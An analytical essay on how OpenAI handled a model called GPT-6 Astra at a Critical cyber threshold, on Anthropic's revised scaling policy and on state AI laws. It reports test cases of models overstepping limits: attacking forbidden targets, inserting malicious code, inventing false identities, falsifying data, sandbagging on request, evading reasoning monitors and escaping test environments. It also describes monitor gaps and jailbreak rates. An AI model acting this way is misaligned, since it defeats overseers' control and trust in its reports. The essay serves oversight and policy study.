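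This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own findings, since the Critical definition requires attacks on "many hardened" systems. The two companies may have used different standards for "hardened", or OpenAI's use of helper agents and web access may explain the different results. Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet.

OpenAI also reports its experts' results for only two targets. On a strict reading, two systems may not be "many", and asking Astra to adapt its browser attack may count as human intervention. OpenAI did not explain how it interpreted either term, but it seems to have read both cautiously. That was reasonable, because a model that can break into a fully protected browser with so little help could probably do the same to other well-defended software.

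A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a broad goal, but the evidence that Astra can do this is less direct. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59 percent. Those results show persistence and planning, but not necessarily new strategies.

### How OpenAI limited the released model

OpenAI planned its safeguards around three kinds of catastrophe: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a financial-system intrusion that causes billions of dollars in losses. It assessed whole campaigns as well as single requests, because an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps across several conversations and accounts.

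The public version of Astra will not write working demonstrations of software flaws, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* by the analyst firm Futurum Group. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to widen that access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved defenders. On authorised exercises that imitate an attacker, Astra completed 7.4 percent of the work with ordinary access and 76.9 percent with Daybreak Blue. Approved users still face limits, and on a separate test that includes work outside the programme's scope, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests.

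Astra also refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, compared with 59 percent for Sol. As in the biology tests, OpenAI had designed the jailbreaks to beat its earlier models, so the comparison overstates Astra's advantage.

The remaining 8.5 percent could still help a persistent attacker. If each new jailbreak had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51). The classifiers in the real product would stop some of those attempts, but OpenAI's automated attacks on the complete system still found new jailbreaks that got it to help write exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing.

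OpenAI relies on a monitoring system similar to the one it uses internally to guard against attacks that nobody has asked for. The system reads Astra's reasoning and actions as the model works, checking for signs that it has gone beyond the user's instructions, and can pause or end the task. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the action and let it continue, but a task that a developer runs through OpenAI's API may simply stop.

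The monitoring has gaps. Some requests from developers contain too little information for OpenAI to connect them or pause the task automatically. OpenAI also doesn't apply the system to one of its older interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. The monitor runs alongside the model without checking each action first, so some harm could occur before it intervenes.

### Less readable reasoning

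These monitors work best if Astra's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's, and that Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Monitors that could also see the model's actions caught far more than those that could see only its reasoning.

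The UK's AISI found a similar change before the release. It rated mathematics problems by how long they take to solve, then tested how hard a problem each model could solve without writing out any reasoning. Astra reached problems of about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. When AISI asked the models to follow a rule about how they wrote their reasoning, Astra complied 93 percent of the time and Sol 48 percent. AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra does so.

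This also affects how much anyone can trust a reassuring result on a capability test. OpenAI doubts that it would notice a model underperforming on purpose, partly because Astra did so in tests when told to. The company relied on low scores to conclude that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. There is no evidence that Astra held back on those tests. If a model does hold back, OpenAI's framework calls for a testing method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

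OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considers good alignment more important than monitoring, and its tests suggested that Astra was better aligned than Sol. It also said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond an unspecified limit unless it had new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### Whether Astra stays within its limits

OpenAI based one alignment test on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to attack. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the forbidden target in about 55 percent of trials, while Astra did so in none.

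AISI got a more worrying result from a different test, which simulated a difficult security exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra broke the intended limits in 60 of 499 trials, or about 12 percent. In some trials, it tried to slip malicious code into an outside software project, or invented false identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra broke the limits in 2 of 500 trials.

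Clear instructions therefore made a large difference, but Astra sometimes did more than they allowed. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes continued after only an automated reply. No real systems were at risk, and Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation. It might behave better in a real system, but AISI warned that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before breaking the rules.

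AISI had already seen behaviour like that in its test. According to Axios, the institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. Most involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and two involved Sol.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, also found an improvement but doubted how much it meant. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested in roughly 40 to 50 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it used. Apollo had only three days for its evaluation and did not consider the low rates substantial evidence either way.

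On 9 September, six days after Astra went on the market, OpenAI added a similar warning to its own results, saying that a test with no failures does not show that a model will be reliable elsewhere.

### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

The 2025 framework sets different obligations for development and release. OpenAI clearly met some of them, but whether it met the others depends on how one reads the text.

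| The 2025 text | What OpenAI did | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards during development if a model has reached Critical or is forecast to | Tightened its controls within a day of suspecting the tier | Yes |
| "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused some work while other work on Astra continued | Unclear |
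| Expect to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Was still rewriting it when Astra neared the threshold | No |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently before release | Wrote a Safeguards Report, consulted the Safety Advisory Group and decided that the safeguards were sufficient | Yes on procedure, but the standard is OpenAI's own judgement |
| Publish test results and information about the safeguards | Published a long system card at launch | Yes |

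The duty to halt is the hardest to assess. It applies to models with Critical capability, and on 7 August OpenAI only suspected that Astra had reached that level, so it could argue that the duty had not yet begun. The company had already restarted the large training run when it confirmed the rating on 1 September. On this reading, the duty began only after most of the delayed work had resumed, and OpenAI could say that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then.

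A more cautious reading would start the duty on 7 August. On that reading, OpenAI did not fully halt development, because work that met the new security requirements could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the stronger word "halt". Fortune also read the framework as a commitment to pause development at Critical.

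OpenAI also did not publish a finished Critical standard before it resumed work. On 18 August, it said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and it publicly described several of them. Ten days later, it restarted the large run because the requirements for that run were in place. It may therefore have had a complete standard internally. The framework requires OpenAI to specify the standard but not to publish it, so keeping it private would not break the rule.

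The public descriptions are less precise than a standard should be. The two main goals in OpenAI's 1 September announcement are to stop malicious users from exploiting Astra's most dangerous abilities and to quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model. The announcement describes the safeguards for each goal and gives some results, but no minimum scores.

OpenAI deserves credit for acting on suspicion and disclosing it almost at once, when it would have been easier to keep testing quietly until the result was clear. The early warning also gave the company almost four weeks to strengthen its safeguards before release. Its main failure was not updating the framework in time. As a result, it designed the standard while the release of a valuable model depended on it, which is when a company has the strongest reason to choose a standard it can meet quickly.

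### The models that followed

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity, refused 79.8 percent and 87.5 percent of the same jailbreak requests. Both were therefore easier to jailbreak than Astra, but an attacker who succeeded would get a less capable model.

OpenAI released the first Astra but decided in September not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

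OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November with a Critical rating in cybersecurity. The company also rated the model High in AI self-improvement, a threshold the first Astra had not reached.

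## What happens when safeguards are not ready

If a model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready, the company can delay the release, restrict access, stop training, or go ahead and explain why. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each promised some form of delay. Anthropic made a more detailed promise than the others but withdrew it in February 2026.

| Company and tier | If the model is due for release | If it is still in development |
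|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | No release until safeguards are sufficient | Development continues behind security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | No release until safeguards are sufficient | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, misuse thresholds | No external release until the governance body accepts the safety case | Development continues, with recommended security |
| Meta's Critical (2025) | No release | Development stops |
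| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Temporary measures, or withdrawal of the model | Temporary measures, or deletion of the weights and a pause in training |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Keep at least ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse; otherwise the leadership decides and explains | The leadership decides and explains |

Companies attach more conditions to a promise to halt training than to a promise to delay a release. A company that delays a release loses sales but can keep improving the model, whereas halting training may lose it its place among the leaders. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, said that if a model reached a warning score before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold or add further protocols, such as more precise tests. This wording allowed the company to choose further testing instead of a pause.

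### The pause Anthropic used to promise

Anthropic introduced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company had to work through a series of steps:

1. Use temporary measures that gave the same assurance as ASL-3 but were quicker to set up. Anthropic could block some answers, pass certain topics to a weaker model, or move the weights to an isolated network.
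2. If those were not enough, withdraw the model from use until the deployment safeguards were ready, or delete the weights if it could not secure them.
3. In the meantime, compare any model in training with the one that needed protection, and pause the training if the new model was at least as capable.

Anthropic expected the harsher steps to be rare and never announced taking them. Its ASL-3 safeguards were ready for the launch of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold.

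The promise also had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research institute, traces how the exception changed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another company had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

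An earlier critique, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, argued that Anthropic's presentation of its scaling policy misled people who work on AI safety, because the text did not strictly require a pause and the company was unlikely to pause in practice.

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching the capability thresholds in its policy. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that did not include the AI R&D-4 threshold.

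### What version 3.0 put in its place

The new policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks every leading developer should take. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The table lists both sets of measures as of version 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every developer |
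|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend protections at least that strong to more uses, and share the most worrying threats with policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security against state attackers |
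| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated AI research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better attacks on its own safeguards, and outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

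Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and misaligned AI, but does not guarantee that it will. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

Anthropic keeps ASL-3 from its AI Safety Levels as a minimum that it promises not to weaken. Protection against theft by states, which was the aim of ASL-4 security, is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, but it did weaken its promise of stronger ones later.

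Anthropic replaced the automatic escalation with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable, grades its own progress, and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it is failing to meet it.

Anthropic has met some of the goals. By April 2026, it had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects, which explore unusual ways to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers. Another goal was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result,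 so outsiders have to take much of this on trust, although the goal was specific enough that a failure would have been hard to hide.

### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4, each report must cover every model publicly available on a chosen date, no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover an internal model if the company determines that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale research without human involvement must always be included.

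Two events call for a separate analysis between Anthropic's reports. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. The other is a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must publish within 30 days of reaching that finding, but it has no deadline for reaching it, so staff could use a risky model for some time before the public hears of it. By comparison, OpenAI announced its suspicions about Astra within a day.

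For each threat, the report must cover the evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, the safeguards in place, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must say whether it believes it has crossed one of its thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risks. In later reports, Anthropic must disclose changes in its safeguards and any Roadmap goals it has missed, and review whether its decisions to use risky internal models between reports still seem reasonable.

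The section on misaligned models in the August 2026 report is an example of such an argument. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour broadly. If that is wrong, Anthropic thinks its monitoring and other controls are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Those controls offer only weak assurance, so the case depends mostly on the earlier claims. The report also includes a review of the argument written by Claude, the model family being assessed.

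The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can remove sensitive material from the public version, but at least 200 employees must receive the full text. Staff can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures but does not judge whether the resulting decisions were safe.

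Anthropic must get a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see almost everything. They may not reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

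Anthropic has begun with looser arrangements. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may write more cautiously. METR had much deeper access for its November study of automated research, though Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published.

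Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, most recently in July:

- **Version 3.1 (April)** clarified the automated-research threshold and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.
- **Version 3.2 (April)** let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers.
- **Version 3.3 (May)** redefined the novel-weapons threshold and refined the rules for analyses between reports.
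- **Version 3.4 (July)** changed the research threshold again, introduced the 30-day coverage rule, and limited the full report to a group of at least 200 staff instead of everyone with regular clearance.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic gives three reasons. Its thresholds proved too ambiguous to persuade governments. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And the safeguards it had sketched for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but decided that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy.

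These reasons all relate to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. In February, Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

A rough calculation shows the strength and the limits of this argument. Suppose five companies each have a model that independently adds a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe. The total chance is about 9.6 percent (1 − 0.98^5). If one company withdraws, the total falls to about 7.8 percent, so most of the danger remains. Yet cutting the chance of a global catastrophe by 1.8 percentage points would be an enormous benefit. To justify continuing, a company therefore has to show that its presence lowers the risk from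 the other four by at least as much as its own model adds. Anthropic believes that its example, research and advocacy do this, but the effect is very hard to measure.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, is more enthusiastic about the change than most of its defenders. He thinks the old policy had perverse effects that would have grown worse, and that no voluntary policy could keep the risks low. Williams and Freund explain one such effect. If reaching a threshold would trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause, a company has a reason not to admit reaching it. When the evidence is ambiguous, the company can easily persuade itself that it hasn't reached the threshold.

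In replies to readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky denies that a voluntary pause was ever the main plan. The aim was to build enough agreement on conditional commitments that governments would write them into law, and Karnofsky's earlier work generally discussed escape clauses too. But the if-then formula in one of those earlier works, the Carnegie Endowment's primer, includes a promise to delay. Even if Karnofsky always expected to rely mainly on regulation, readers had good reason to think that companies were promising to wait.

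### Did the policy lose its force?

According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the rewritten policy, the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. The critique reports that many people now expect the company to make some effort, but nothing that would seriously interfere with its business. It also raises the question of why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

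The change is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised to stop if risks grew too high. The commitments asked companies to name the level of risk at which they would stop, which weakens the defense Anthropic could offer that it has not named one.

Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view and became more positive. They mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and actually pausing would have convincingly signaled danger. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies the release would probably have less effect. They are less troubled by this than some critics, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and because the promise had always been conditional.

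Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, which it believed would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. The third option was to drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. Williams and Freund prefer this one because "it's better to be honest about constraints". They also value the new reports on internal models.

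That argument justifies dropping the pause better than it justifies the rest of the policy. Anthropic could have made other binding promises that do not depend on its rivals. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum budget or staff for the Roadmap goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain level. Anthropic could do either and stay at the frontier. They add that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had by March 2026.

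### The first threshold under the new policy

In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its automated-research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on any model it had released. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written partly by a bot, quotes the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. At the start of the month, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had.

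The day before, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling of progress that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Some outsiders thought the company was late. Four days earlier, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

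Both sides of the debate about version 3.0 can cite this episode. Anthropic declared a very serious threshold based on a forecast, without waiting for proof, as Karnofsky would expect of a company once a declaration no longer forces it to stop. But the declaration had little immediate effect. Anthropic made it in a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

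The policy's plan for this threshold is the security research, logging, alignment work and reports in the table above. Parts of this plan were already under way, and it does not include a pause. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" when it filed. It is unclear whether outside review is now compulsory, because that rule depends on a report covering a *model* that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its decision on its progress as a company.

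Less than three weeks later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In an essay published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several delays, but news reports differ on what was delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the public release of its latest model and limited employees' use of it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks.

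Anthropic's pause on general releases, its delay of one model's full internal deployment, and its training delay are probably separate decisions, because the reasons differ. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused general releases because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He wrote that it had delayed full internal deployment of one model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring. Nolan links the training delay to alignment and the security of the weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that it could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

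Anthropic paused nine months after it dropped its promise to do so. The pause is evidence against critics who thought the company would never let safety interfere with its plans. It is weaker evidence that the policy works. Version 3.4 did not require the delay, and Amodei did not publish the standard for ending it, so Anthropic could have resumed after two weeks without breaking any rule.

Investors' reaction also bears on the claim that a company can't afford to slow down alone. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, though other news may have contributed, and six weeks is a short pause. A year-long pause while OpenAI and Google released several new models would be a much harder test.

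Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants development to go more slowly. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company is moving more than 100 additional staff from model-building to safety and security work, and will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to train the next one. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when the new model is significantly more powerful.

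These steps came after widespread criticism. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement against the company's risk-taking, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026). The Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, led the statement. But Anthropic had already planned some work on the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a Roadmap goal from October was to propose policies on the speed of research and the release of dangerous models.

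### When a competitor changes the rules

OpenAI can lower its safeguards because of what a rival does. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own requirements in that area, but only if it:

- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
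- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The duty to disclose is the most useful of these conditions because it would alert regulators and customers. The condition that OpenAI remain more protective than the rival is weaker than it sounds, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet it. OpenAI has apparently never announced such a change. It may not need to, since the Safety Advisory Group can already consider rival models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

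Anthropic's current commitments mostly work in the opposite direction. Williams and Freund point out that the company used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if rivals did not match it. It now starts from a lower one and promises to raise it in certain cases:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
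- **Every relevant competitor is safe.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

This list omits the most likely situation, in which several companies have models of similar strength and at least one of them can't show that its model is safe. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it isn't clearly ahead and its rivals aren't all careful. The November declaration makes this gap more than hypothetical. Anthropic now expects to have a qualifying model, but OpenAI releases models of comparable strength within weeks, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else is close.

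If Anthropic believes the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, it can still justify going ahead by arguing that its own models add relatively little. The Risk Report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This is a better safeguard than the old footnote because people other than the chief executive have to agree. The August report probably didn't need this approval, since Anthropic considered the risks it examined to be low.

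### What the law adds

Companies can change a voluntary promise whenever they like, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits that freedom. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, with an initial market value of $1.5 trillion.

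California's law requires the framework to cover topics including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of the weights, but it doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. A company that promises to halt training can break the law by continuing, while one that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" probably can't. The law therefore raises the stakes of breaking existing promises, which gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

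California explicitly regulates internal use. A large developer must explain how it manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. It must also review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. These duties could apply to a model like those that broke out of their test environments in 2026, but they do not require a particular level of containment.

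New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An outside auditor could find that a company had ignored its own framework, which is hard to tell from published documents alone.

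The European Union comes closer to requiring safety itself. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and they can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to stop developing, selling or using a model unless they find its systemic risks acceptable. Regulators can fine companies that breach the Act's duties. Each company still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the EU's AI Office can question them. The code covers development, use and release, but the Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it is less clear how far it applies to a model that is never released.

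OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for these laws. The framework covers the risk that a model circumvents oversight, both for models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", and divides that risk into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier if it does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably tell whether it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts on AI self-improvement.

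OpenAI also commits to a plan for safety incidents. Staff must investigate the cause, contain the harm and work out whether the law requires a report. If the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, OpenAI may approve its continued development, internal use and release. If the risk is too high, the document rules out deployment but does not specify what happens to the model's training.

The legal force of a safety commitment depends partly on which document contains it. OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical threshold is in its Preparedness Framework, but the company has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under Californian law. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that broke a promise found only in its voluntary document would probably not violate the duty to follow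 its official one. It could still break the law, because California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But a prosecutor would have to show that the statement was misleading, which is harder than showing that the company broke a rule in its official framework.

None of these laws gives an American regulator the power to judge safeguards inadequate and order a halt. Amodei now proposes a similar power. Johnson reports that he is open to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but prefers a rule that blocks the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist, because that rule would reward companies for building safer technology. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted. Such a law would restore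 much of what Anthropic dropped in February and apply it to rivals too, removing Anthropic's main reason for dropping it.
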